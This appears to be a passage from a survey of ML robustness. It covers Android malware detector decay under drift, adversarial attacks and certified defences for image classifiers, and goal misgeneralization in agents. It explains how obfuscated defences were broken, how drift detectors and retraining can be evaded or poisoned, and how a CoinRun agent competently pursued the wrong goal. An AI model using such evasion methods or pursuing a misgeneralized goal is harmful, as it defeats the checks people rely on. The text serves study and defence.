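Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They trained detectors on the 2014 apps and tested them on apps from the next two years. Drebin, which weighs features such as the permissions an app requests, scored 0.91 in cross-validation but 0.58 on the later apps. MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call each other, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. A deep learning detector that used Drebin's features scored about the same as Drebin in cross-validation but slightly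 higher on the later apps, at 0.64.

MaMaDroid's developers had reported an $F_1$ of up to 0.99 on data with 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained and tested it on data with 90% malware, it scored 0.96 even in the correct time order. That is only slightly better than flagging every app, which would give a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and so an $F_1$ of 0.95.

Cross-validation can still estimate how a detector would perform if malware stopped changing, but it was a mistake to present that estimate as the performance a user should expect.

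### Area Under Time

To compare detectors that decay at different speeds, Pendlebury and colleagues reduce each one's monthly scores to a single number, the Area Under Time (AUT). They take each pair of consecutive test periods, find the mean of the two scores, and average these means:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{s_1+s_2}{2} + \frac{s_2+s_3}{2} + \dots + \frac{s_{N-1}+s_N}{2}\right)$$

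Here $N$ is the number of periods, and $s_1$ to $s_N$ are the detector's scores in each period, such as its monthly $F_1$. The values of 0.58, 0.32 and 0.64 above are AUTs over 24 months.

Suppose a detector scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 in four periods. Its AUT is

$$\frac{0.85 + 0.70 + 0.55}{3} = 0.70$$

A detector that scores 0.70 in every period has the same AUT as the one that falls from 0.90 to 0.50. If the contract sets a floor of 0.75, the declining detector meets it for two periods and the steady one never does. A company that can replace its detector after two periods should buy the declining one, but the AUT doesn't show this. The AUT also doesn't show the direction of change, since a detector that improved from 0.50 to 0.90 through the same scores would also get 0.70.

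In the experiment, Drebin beat the deep learning detector for the first few months and then fell behind. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest that a user who cannot retrain might start with Drebin and switch to the deep learning detector later. They could recommend this only because they had also plotted the score for each month.

### What it costs to slow the decay

A team can slow the decay by withholding uncertain verdicts, by paying experts to label a few apps for retraining, or by labelling every app and retraining regularly. Apps left without a verdict are quarantined, and somebody has to inspect them. Pendlebury and colleagues compared these three responses over the two test years.

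| Response | Apps to label | Apps in quarantine | AUT, Drebin | AUT, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Reject uncertain predictions | 0 | 10,283 for Drebin, 3,595 for MaMaDroid | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Label the most uncertain 1% each month | 709 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Label the most uncertain 5% | 3,589 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Label the most uncertain 10% | 7,189 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
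| Label everything and retrain monthly | 71,988 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Choosing which apps the experts should label is called active learning, and *Trident* describes it as the predominant response to malware drift. Labelling 1% of the apps this way, about one a day, gave Drebin more than half the improvement it got from labelling all of them. Labelling all of them would take almost 100 labels a day, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can manage 80. Their apps were only a sample, though, and a store that received 20,000 new apps a day would need 200 labels a day to cover 1%.

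The experiment also tested retraining under easier conditions than a company would face in practice. Antivirus companies revise their verdicts on an app for about a year before they settle, and Pendlebury and colleagues deliberately used apps old enough to have settled verdicts. A company that retrains every month has to use newer, less reliable verdicts as labels.

Another option, which needs no new labels, is to train the detector on a larger share of malware than users encounter, so that it flags more apps. Raising the share to 50% lifted MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.32 to 0.53 and cut the malware it missed from 5,689 apps to 2,689, but increased false alarms from 274 to 4,160. That many false alarms might be acceptable for a team of analysts, but not for an app store that blocks whatever the detector flags.

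### Rejecting unfamiliar apps

The rejection method in the table relied on the detector's own probabilities, and it made MaMaDroid's score worse. A system called Transcend (2017) instead compares each new app with earlier ones, using tools from conformal inference, the method behind the prediction sets in the previous section. Barbero and colleagues describe it and develop a successor, Transcendent. The procedure has three steps:

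1. The detector classifies the new app, for example as harmless.
2. The system computes the app's credibility, which is the share of earlier apps in that class that are at least as unusual as the new one.
3. If the credibility is below a threshold for that class, the app goes into quarantine.

If 30 of 1,000 earlier harmless apps are at least as unusual as the new app, the new app's credibility is 0.03. This is below a threshold of 0.10, so the system withholds the verdict.

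The original Transcend had to retrain the detector once for every training example. Barbero and colleagues estimate that this would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their data. They saved time by setting aside groups of apps for comparison, and their fastest version needed 11.5 hours. They also found a bias in Transcend's original test, which had simulated drift by joining two separate collections of apps. Malware differed much more between the two collections than it normally changes over time, so the drift was easier to detect.

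For their own test, they trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and ran it on the following four years:

| Version of Transcendent | AUT without rejection | AUT on the apps it kept | AUT on the apps it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation of the original | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Fastest version | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Majority vote of ten models | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

Thresholds on Drebin's own probabilities did far worse, with AUTs of 0.39 to 0.53 on the apps they kept.

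The high scores cover only the apps that received a verdict. An $F_1$ of zero on the apps that the first two versions rejected means that the detector would have caught none of the malware among them. The zeros do not support Barbero and colleagues' conclusion that it would have misclassified every rejected app, because $F_1$ does not count harmless apps classified correctly. Some of the quarantined apps may therefore not have needed inspection.

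The detector also quarantined more apps each year. The team had set the thresholds to reject at most 15% of apps, or about 20 a day, but the average over four years was 26 a day, or more than 38,000 inspections in total. This is within the estimated capacity of 80 labels a day, though again only for a sample of apps. A contract for such a system should limit the size of the quarantine as well as set a minimum standard for the remaining verdicts, because otherwise the system could meet that standard by withholding every difficult verdict.

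### Retraining without experts

Some systems use their own predictions as labels, which avoids the cost of expert labeling. Barbero and colleagues tested one of these, DroidEvolver, over two years. Its performance was mediocre but fairly stable until the last four months, when wrong labels made the model worse and it then produced more wrong labels. The AI Act requires providers to reduce this kind of feedback loop.

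A detector retrained only on recent apps can also forget older malware that is still in circulation. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists several ways around this. Teams can mix old and new examples in each round of training, or combine the votes of several models trained on different periods. They can retrain on a fixed schedule or wait for a sign of drift, such as a sequential alarm. But the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

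### Twelve years of Android apps

Two or four years of test data may cover only one episode of change. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 for lack of data. Their malware belongs to 1,380 known families, but only ten of these appear in every year up to 2024. They trained four standard detectors on 2013 and 2014. The table shows the results for the one that did best on apps from the same two years:

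| Test apps | $F_1$ | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 0.97 | 2% | 2.7% | 98% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 51% | 1.9% | 86% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64% | 1.3% | 84% |

The detector kept recognising harmless apps, and almost all of the decline came from missed malware. Much of this decline does not show up in accuracy. In the last period, the detector missed nearly two thirds of malware but would still, on average, have met a contract requiring 80% accuracy.

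Scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered for 2019 to 2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. Extrapolating from the first few years could not have predicted the later scores.

About 37% of the apps are malware, because Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malware and harmless apps so that detectors would be exposed to more malware families. This breaks the third rule of Pendlebury and colleagues. The share also varies from year to year, which changes the $F_1$ even if the detector performs equally well. The most recent results are based on very little malware, with 794 examples from 2024 and 23 from 2025, compared with more than 46,000 from 2020. Because the figures for 2018 to 2025 are averages over years, the 23 examples from 2025 count as much as the 46,000 from 2020. The drop between 2016 and 2017 is better supported, since even the smaller of those years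 has more than 21,000 examples of malware.

Even the labels change over time. Haque and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs had flagged it. When they checked again, scanners no longer flagged 5% of the malware from 2017.

They also tested CADE, a method designed to cope with drift. On an older collection that covers 2012 to 2018, it had an $F_1$ of 0.89 and missed 12% of malware. On the new collection, it had an $F_1$ of 0.44, missed 47% of malware, and flagged 17% of harmless apps. A method that copes with drift over one period may therefore fail over a longer one, although the two $F_1$ scores are hard to compare directly because the collections contain different shares of malware.

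### Testing for drift and evasion together

Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate attacks as an artificial, worst-case form of drift. Historical data contain only part of this threat. Malware writers in 2017 were trying to evade the detectors of that time and had never seen the model that a researcher trained years later. An attacker who could study that model might evade it more often, so a good score on past malware doesn't show that a detector would withstand an adaptive attack.

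Recent studies have started to examine drift and attacks together. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attack a malware classifier together with the drift detector that monitors it. They find that attacks on classifiers work differently against drift detectors, which have a different purpose and design, so results for a classifier alone are a poor guide to how the pair will behave. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) examines whether detectors that adapt to drift can also withstand attackers, under white-box and black-box threat models.

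A drift detector can make evasion harder, since malware then has to look both harmless and familiar. But when Barbero and colleagues applied Transcendent to Drebin, they measured familiarity by an app's distance from the boundary between malware and harmless apps. An app far on the harmless side counts as typical of harmless apps, even if it is a new kind of malware. Active learning that selects the most uncertain apps misses such malware too, because the experts who label apps never see those the detector confidently classifies as harmless. Sending them a few randomly chosen apps as well would help.

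The responses to drift also give attackers new targets. An attacker could submit so many odd but harmless apps that analysts cannot keep up with the quarantine. Retraining on newly collected apps gives attackers a chance to poison the training data, and the risk is greater if nobody checks the labels.

Writing a threat model is also harder for malware than for images, where researchers often limit the attacker to small changes in each pixel. A malware author can rewrite most of a program as long as it still carries out the attack, so a limit based on the attacker's effort, like the one in Dalvi and colleagues' game, fits better. A realistic test would replay apps in date order, let attackers revise their programs after each update to the detector, and count the effort of those revisions against them.

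## Image classifiers under attack and under shift

The usual threat model for image classifiers allows an attacker to make only small changes to each pixel. This is narrow, but it lets researchers state the limit exactly and search for the worst change within it. Most of these researchers use CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, or ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. Other researchers study shift by testing classifiers on images with fog or blur and on pictures from new sources. Since 2023, a benchmark has combined both kinds of test by attacking classifiers on shifted images.

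### The worst input within a bound

An adversarial test takes an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the classifier wrong. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) expresses the search as a maximisation:

$$x_{adv} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{x+\delta \,\in\, \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss, and $\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of images within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original image $x$. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common search method, repeatedly calculates which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, takes a small step in that direction, and pulls back any pixel that has moved too far.

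The usual bound for CIFAR-10 is $\epsilon = 8/255$. Each pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8. That is about 3% of the range, so a person would normally see the same picture. The usual bound for ImageNet is $4/255$.

This bound, written $\ell_\infty$, limits the largest change to any one number. Another common bound, $\ell_2$, limits the overall length of the change, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1:

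$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \;\le\; 0.5$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. The $\ell_2$ bound lets an attacker move one number by half its range, which the $\ell_\infty$ bound forbids. The $\ell_\infty$ bound lets an attacker move every number by 8 levels, but that change has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, more than three times what the $\ell_2$ bound allows. A classifier that withstands one kind of attack may therefore fail against the other.

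*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly, but an attacker can find an allowed change that causes an error for 25 of those, its robust accuracy is 65%. The measure takes the worst case for each image and then averages over the images, so a classifier with a high score can still be vulnerable on some of them.

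Calculating robust accuracy exactly is impractical for all but small networks. Testers instead run an attack and measure the share of images the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more errors.

### Min-max training

The main defence, adversarial training, makes the attack part of the training process. In the form that Madry and colleagues made standard in 2018, the objective is:

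$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{x+\delta \,\in\, \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

The inner maximisation finds the worst change to each training image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on these altered images. If the attack takes ten steps for every update, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

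The objective resembles the definition of trustworthiness in the first section, with $\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)$ as the set of admissible changes. But training does not guarantee that the model meets the requirement, because PGD can miss the worst change and the model may behave differently on images outside the training set.

### How strong-looking defences fell

After researchers discovered adversarial examples in deep networks, they proposed many defences. Some made the usual attacks fail without making the classifier more robust.

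For example, a defence might round every brightness value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the loss appears flat, PGD has no direction to follow, and the classifier scores well in the test. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the direction, then give the altered image to the real classifier. Other defences added random noise, which attackers countered by averaging over many random draws.

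Athalye and colleagues described this problem, known as gradient obfuscation, in 2018. Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks. But according to Croce and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues later showed that new adaptive attacks could still break many defences whose developers had tried to test them this way. Developers who want their defence to work may stop looking for attacks too early, and an attack that breaks one defence may not work against another.

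### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, released in 2020, was an attempt to give every defence the same demanding test. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

- PGD with automatically adjusted steps, using the ordinary training loss
- PGD with a loss based on the gaps between the classifier's scores, which stays the same if a developer multiplies all the scores by a constant
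- an attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label
- Square Attack, a black-box method that doesn't need gradients

The last attack helps against defences that hide their gradients. AutoAttack also has no settings to tune, so a developer can't weaken it by choosing too few steps. In a large comparison, almost all the defences had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their original papers had reported.

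RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. To keep the results reliable, Croce and colleagues excluded classifiers that have zero gradients, give random outputs or run an optimisation procedure for each new image. The leaderboard flags results where AutoAttack may have overestimated robustness. Outsiders can also submit results from adaptive attacks, and the leaderboard then shows the lowest known robust accuracy. These submissions matter because developers can tune a defence to a fixed test.

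In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 entry under the 8/255 bound had 66.56% robust accuracy and 92.23% ordinary accuracy. *Initial Query*, a test question for language models on Nicholas Carlini's website, includes a copy of the table from around 2024. The top entry in that copy, from 2023, had 71.07% robust accuracy and 93.27% ordinary accuracy, so it still failed on about 29% of images under changes that people would barely notice.

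### Randomized smoothing as a certificate

Attacks can show that a classifier is vulnerable, but not that it is safe, even if they all fail. A certificate proves that no change to an image within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer, so certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy. If attacks cause errors on 34 of 100 images and certificates prove that the classifier stays correct on 40 others, its robust accuracy is between 40% and 66%.

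Randomized smoothing can provide such certificates for large networks. Random defences often only make attacks harder, but the RobustBench project makes an exception for those with provable guarantees, such as the 2019 method of Cohen and colleagues, according to a copy of its description on the research software site Ecosyste.ms. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each, and returns the most frequent answer.

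Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most frequent answer, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No change with an $\ell_2$ length below $R$ can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is

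$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\big(1.28 - (-1.28)\big) \approx 0.64$$

The proof assumes the worst classifier that could have produced these probabilities. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $r$, all its noisy copies move with it. In the worst case, the position of $p_A$ on the bell curve falls by $r/\sigma$, and that of $p_B$ rises by the same amount. At a distance of 0.64, both positions reach zero, which corresponds to a probability of 50%, so the two answers tie. At any shorter distance, the original answer remains more probable.

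More noise doesn't always give a larger radius. If a developer doubles the noise to 1.0, and the noisier images are so hard for the ordinary classifier to label that the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, the radius shrinks to 0.52.

For a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 3 levels out of 255 to every colour value, so the certificate doesn't cover the standard attack of 8 levels per value. It also doesn't cover a sticker, a rotation or thick fog that changes the image by more than 0.64 in total, as these usually would. Testers estimate the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with high confidence, and each answer can require thousands of runs of the classifier.

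A certificate also does not show that the answer is correct. If the classifier classifies 90% of noisy copies of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the formula certifies the mistake. A deployed system could compute a radius for each new image without labels, but after a distribution shift or training on poisoned data, it might certify many wrong answers.

### Tests of natural shift

The best-known test of natural changes to images is ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 artificial corruptions to the ImageNet test photographs: three types of noise, four of blur, three of weather, and five digital changes such as low contrast and heavy compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, giving 75 altered test sets. Because nobody is trying to fool the classifier, testers usually report its average accuracy across all 75.

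Artificial fog is convenient because the correct labels stay known, but real changes are more varied. ImageNet-V2 consists of new photographs from Flickr, and classifiers perform worse on it than on the original ImageNet test set. *OOD-CV* (2021) separates real images by what has changed, such as an object's shape or texture, its surroundings or the weather. These categories can help developers find the cause of a failure, unlike a single score for all new photographs.

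WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets, uses shifts that arise in real applications. For tumour detection, researchers train a classifier on tissue images from some hospitals and test it on images from another. For satellite images, the test data come from later years than the training data, and researchers also measure accuracy in the region of the world where it is lowest. Robey (2024) used both datasets in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* to test methods for coping with unfamiliar domains.

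Researchers measure the drop in several ways. If accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, the difference is 18 percentage points. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) instead divides performance on shifted data by performance on ordinary data, which here gives 0.8. A further measure, effective robustness, compares a classifier with others that do equally well on ordinary images:

$$R'(f) = R_{ood}(f) - \beta\big(R_{id}(f)\big)$$

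Here $R_{id}$ and $R_{ood}$ are the scores on ordinary and shifted data, and $\beta$ is a line fitted to the scores of many classifiers. If classifiers with 90% accuracy on ordinary data typically score 68% on shifted data, one that scores 72% has an effective robustness of 4 points. The measure makes sense because scores on ordinary and shifted images follow a straight line for several natural shifts, as *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports. A developer can use it to check whether a new method helps with the shift beyond any gain in ordinary accuracy. A hospital that requires 80% accuracy on shifted data should still reject this classifier, because 72% is too low.

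An average over severities can also mislead. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that a model's advantage at one severity may disappear when the shift becomes slightly stronger, and reports this brittleness in large pretrained models too. Testers should therefore check every severity a contract covers.

### Attacks on shifted images

RobustBench tests classifiers on ordinary photographs under attack, and ImageNet-C tests them on altered photographs without an attack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) combine the two in *OODRobustBench* by attacking altered photographs. They evaluated 706 classifiers, taking 187 from published work and training the rest themselves.

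Their benchmark contains 23 dataset shifts, made up of the 15 corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich, four alternative sets of images for CIFAR-10, and four for ImageNet. On each altered set, they attack the classifier with the same kind of attack used in its training. Each classifier needs 80 rounds of attacks, so they replaced AutoAttack with a method about 32 times faster. The substitute appears strong enough, because it gives a robust accuracy of 70.7% for one leading classifier, compared with 70.69% on the leaderboard copy from around 2024.

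The benchmark also has six threat shifts, which apply unfamiliar attacks to ordinary images. Two of them use a larger bound or a different distance measure. The others recolour the image, move parts of it slightly, or limit the change using a neural network's measure of how similar the original and altered images appear.

The table shows the average fall in robust accuracy, in percentage points:

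| Training data and attack | Fall under dataset shift | Fall under threat shift |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 27 | 22 |

Some conditions reduce accuracy much more than average. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack falls by 30 points with fog and 32 with low contrast. Individual classifiers also have surprising weaknesses. One classifier, HAT, lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9, and its overall rank dropped from 22nd to 57th.

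Results for five CIFAR-10 classifiers show why the combined test is necessary. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, shifted images | Robust accuracy, ordinary images | Robust accuracy, shifted images | Robust accuracy, unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM, trained with synthetic images | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 35.8 |
| AS, which combines two networks | 95.2 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
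| HAT | 88.1 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 35.1 | 30.2 |
| HE | 85.1 | 66.9 | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 |
| CARD-Deck, built to resist corruptions | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

If the definition of trustworthiness covers both changing data and adversaries, passing a separate test for each is not enough. Suppose a contract requires at least 60% accuracy, whatever the weather and whether or not someone attacks. BDM meets this requirement on shifted images without attacks (76.0%) and on ordinary images with attacks (70.7%), but its accuracy falls to 44.4% when an attacker alters shifted images.

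Even the 44.4% figure is an average over corruptions, severities and natural shifts, so the developer would still have to find the score for the worst condition.

Li and colleagues also found that, for most dataset shifts, robust accuracy on shifted images rises linearly with robust accuracy on ordinary images. A developer can therefore often use robust accuracy on ordinary images to choose between classifiers. But the slope can be shallow. For fog on ImageNet, it is about 0.1, so a gain of 10 points on ordinary images brings only about 1 point in fog.

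Extending these lines to a perfect score on the standard test gives a predicted upper limit for existing methods. Under dataset shift, the limit is 66% for CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 71% for CIFAR-10 with $\ell_2$ attacks, and 43% for ImageNet. Under threat shift, the limits are 52%, 35% and 52%, in the same order.

These ceilings are uncertain because no classifier is close enough to 100% to check them. Where the linear relation is weak, the classifiers that depart from it are mostly the strongest ones. Some methods also beat the linear prediction under unfamiliar attacks, HE by 16 points and AS by 9. Some past defences made attacks fail without making the classifier robust, so it would be wise to try adaptive versions of these attacks before relying on the gains.

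More training data, better network designs and larger networks raised robust accuracy, but Li and colleagues found that most such techniques did little to exceed the predicted ceilings. Methods for coping with natural shift didn't help against attacks unless combined with adversarial training. One such combination did worse than ordinary adversarial training under both kinds of shift.

The findings are more or less discouraging depending on whether losses are measured in percentage points or as a share of the original score. Li and colleagues conclude that more robust classifiers lose more under shift. BDM loses 26 points under dataset shift, while FBF, a much weaker classifier in their comparison, loses 18, falling from 43.3% to 25.3%. But BDM keeps 63% of its original score and FBF keeps 58%. A user who needs a minimum level of performance would choose BDM, because it still scores higher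 than FBF after the shift.

### Trade-offs with accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat. In Robey's experiments on CIFAR-10, training with more emphasis on robustness lowered ordinary accuracy and raised robust accuracy in both networks he tried. The OODRobustBench website describes this trade-off as well known and reports the same pattern among the benchmark's classifiers.

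But both scores can improve over time. Between the 2021 leaderboard and the copy from around 2024, the top model's ordinary accuracy rose by 1 point and its robust accuracy by 4.5. Robey also reports a training method that improved on earlier ones on both scores. The trade-off therefore describes the choices available with a given method, data and network size, and better methods or more data can improve them.

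Theory also gives reason to doubt that the conflict is fixed. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) defines a classifier's stability as the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different answer. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, a classifier that fits noisy training data almost perfectly can be highly stable only if it has many more parameters than training examples, on the order of $n \times d$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the data.

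CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so this product is about 154 million. The real requirement could be much smaller, since photographs don't vary freely in all 3,072 dimensions and the theorem leaves constants unspecified. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, wider networks were more stable and had higher test accuracy.

This result is compatible with Robey's, because he changed the training goal for a given network, while von Berg and colleagues changed the network's size. Average distance is also a lenient measure, since it can be large even when a tenth of a classifier's inputs lie right next to a boundary. The theory gives no bounds on errors under distribution shift, so a developer can't use it to predict whether a larger network will stay accurate in fog.

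The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) provides a simple rule for judging whether a trade-off is worthwhile. If a share $q$ of inputs come from an attacker, hardening a model pays when

$$\text{benefit} > \frac{1-q}{q} \times \text{cost}$$

On ordinary images, the classifier BDM is 3.3 points less accurate than CARD-Deck without an attack but 69.7 points more accurate under attack, so it is the better choice if attackers alter more than about 4.5% of images. On shifted images, BDM loses 7.5 points without an attack and gains 43.9 under attack, which raises that threshold to about 15%. If each successful attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold for ordinary images would drop to about 0.5%.

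The rule assumes that attackers don't react to the choice of model. If a company installs CARD-Deck because attacks are rare, criminals who learn that it fails on 99% of attacked images have a good reason to start attacking.

### Trade-offs between kinds of robustness

CARD-Deck resists corruptions but almost no attacks, which shows that a classifier can have one kind of robustness without the other. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared effective robustness to corruptions and attacks with effective robustness to four natural shifts in photographs and video. The eight correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.61. The paper concludes that robustness to corruptions and attacks also generally doesn't transfer to natural shifts, although the correlations for two video datasets, at 0.30 to 0.61, are consistent with a modest connection.

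Li and colleagues say that adversarial training also improves accuracy on corrupted images, so robustness to attack and robustness to shift can be weakly correlated without conflicting. The trade-offs between different attacks are clearer. Standard adversarial training gave one network a robust accuracy of 49% against the familiar attack and 19% against unfamiliar ones that don't use an $\ell_p$ bound. A method designed for broader protection, which combined two techniques on a larger network, scored 29% and 55%, but its ordinary accuracy was 73%, compared with 83% for standard adversarial training. Neither would meet a requirement of 50% against both types of attack.

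### Whether small changes resemble real attacks

Attackers outside the laboratory rarely need invisible changes. The stickers on road signs and the cropped phishing pages in the first section are easy to see. A person putting a sticker on a sign can't control every pixel in a car's camera image, because distance, angle and light keep changing. A classifier could withstand every change of 8 levels per colour value and still misclassify a sign with a sticker on it.

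Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* that natural problems such as blur and bad weather are more likely than attacks in real use, and that research has neglected them. They report that accuracy often falls by as much as 30–40% on degraded images.

Small-perturbation tests are still useful. If an invisible change to an image switches the classifier's label from cat to truck, the classifier is relying on something other than what people see, which is a definite fault. Because the correct label stays the same, testers can also check millions of altered images without relabelling them. Some attackers do control every pixel, such as someone who uploads an image to a website that filters forbidden pictures. The standard test is close to a real threat model for that filter, although the attacker could also crop or recolour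 the image.

Croce and colleagues call resistance to these small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness. It is necessary for the upload filter, but not for the road sign if its attacker can't make changes that fine. Data from Li and colleagues support the claim that it isn't sufficient. Robustness to one $\ell_p$ attack predicts robustness to $\ell_p$ attacks that are larger or use a different norm fairly well, and it also predicts resistance to recolouring. On CIFAR-10, however, $\ell_\infty$ robustness has almost no relation to robustness against attacks that move parts of the image. A good RobustBench score is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will resist attackers who distort an image, and developers who expect such attackers should test for distortion directly.

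### Whether the testing tools are still maintained

A company that wants to repeat these tests every year needs software that still works. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 open-source robustness testing tools on GitHub. They counted a tool as active if its main version had changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026.

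Five tools were active, 22 were inactive and one was archived. AutoAttack, last changed in 2023, was inactive. So was CleverHans, although it had more than 6,400 stars, the site's measure of public interest. The researchers estimate that half of all tools become inactive within about three years and five months of their first recorded change, and that only 30% are still active after five years.

The 180-day rule doesn't distinguish between finished and neglected tools, and an inactive tool can still work. AutoAttack, for example, has a fixed set of four attacks, and leaving it unchanged makes scores from different years easier to compare. But AutoAttack depends on other software that does change, and an update to that software can stop it from running. An old tool may also give a good score to a classifier that a newer attack would break.

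The tools also limit what a company can test, because 89% of the attacks they include are evasion attacks and few are poisoning or backdoor attacks. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that companies record each tool's exact version, its maintenance status and the software it ran with. Without that record, a company that scores 66% one year and 61% the next can't easily tell whether its classifier got worse or the test got harder.

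## AI agents that must keep to their instructions

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task step by step using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. It takes actions itself, whereas somebody else decides what to do with an image classifier's answer. The agent's objective is to complete the task its user sets while keeping within limits on what it may do.

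When conditions change, an agent can lose the ability to do its task, as a classifier does in fog, or it can stay fully able but pursue something else. A delivery robot might get stuck in snow, or it might drive expertly through the snow to the wrong house. A stuck robot does little harm and its owner soon notices, but an agent that works competently towards the wrong goal can do far more damage before anyone stops it.

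### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues produced the standard example of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game, using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward for success. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

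For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. It kept its skills in the new levels but pursued the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

The training reward could not have revealed the problem. Let $R_{\text{coin}}$ be the reward the agent received, and $R_{\text{end}}$ the reward it would have received from a designer who wanted it to reach the wall. In every training run,

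$$R_{\text{coin}} = R_{\text{end}}$$

An agent that seeks coins and one that heads for the wall therefore earn the same score in training and in any test that leaves the coin in its usual place. The designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, but the agent learned something else that fitted the same data.

Testers can tell the two failures apart only if they measure skill separately from success. Suppose an agent collects the coin in 20 of 100 test levels. If it died at an obstacle in the other 80, it needs more practice. If it reached the end of all 80 without the coin, more practice on the training levels would only make it better at reaching the end, not at collecting the coin.

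The failure became less common as Langosco and colleagues made training more varied by placing the coin at random in a larger share of the levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that modest variety could be enough, since an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. But developers have to know what to vary. The position of a coin is an obvious candidate, but the choice is harder for an agent that handles office work, because many things in its training tasks may have happened to coincide with what its users wanted.

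*CoinRun* (2023) claims a different solution, an agent called ACE that pursued the coin even though the coin was on the right in every training level. ACE kept learning in the changed levels, without any information about rewards there. This makes it an adaptive system, which may make mistakes until it has adapted.

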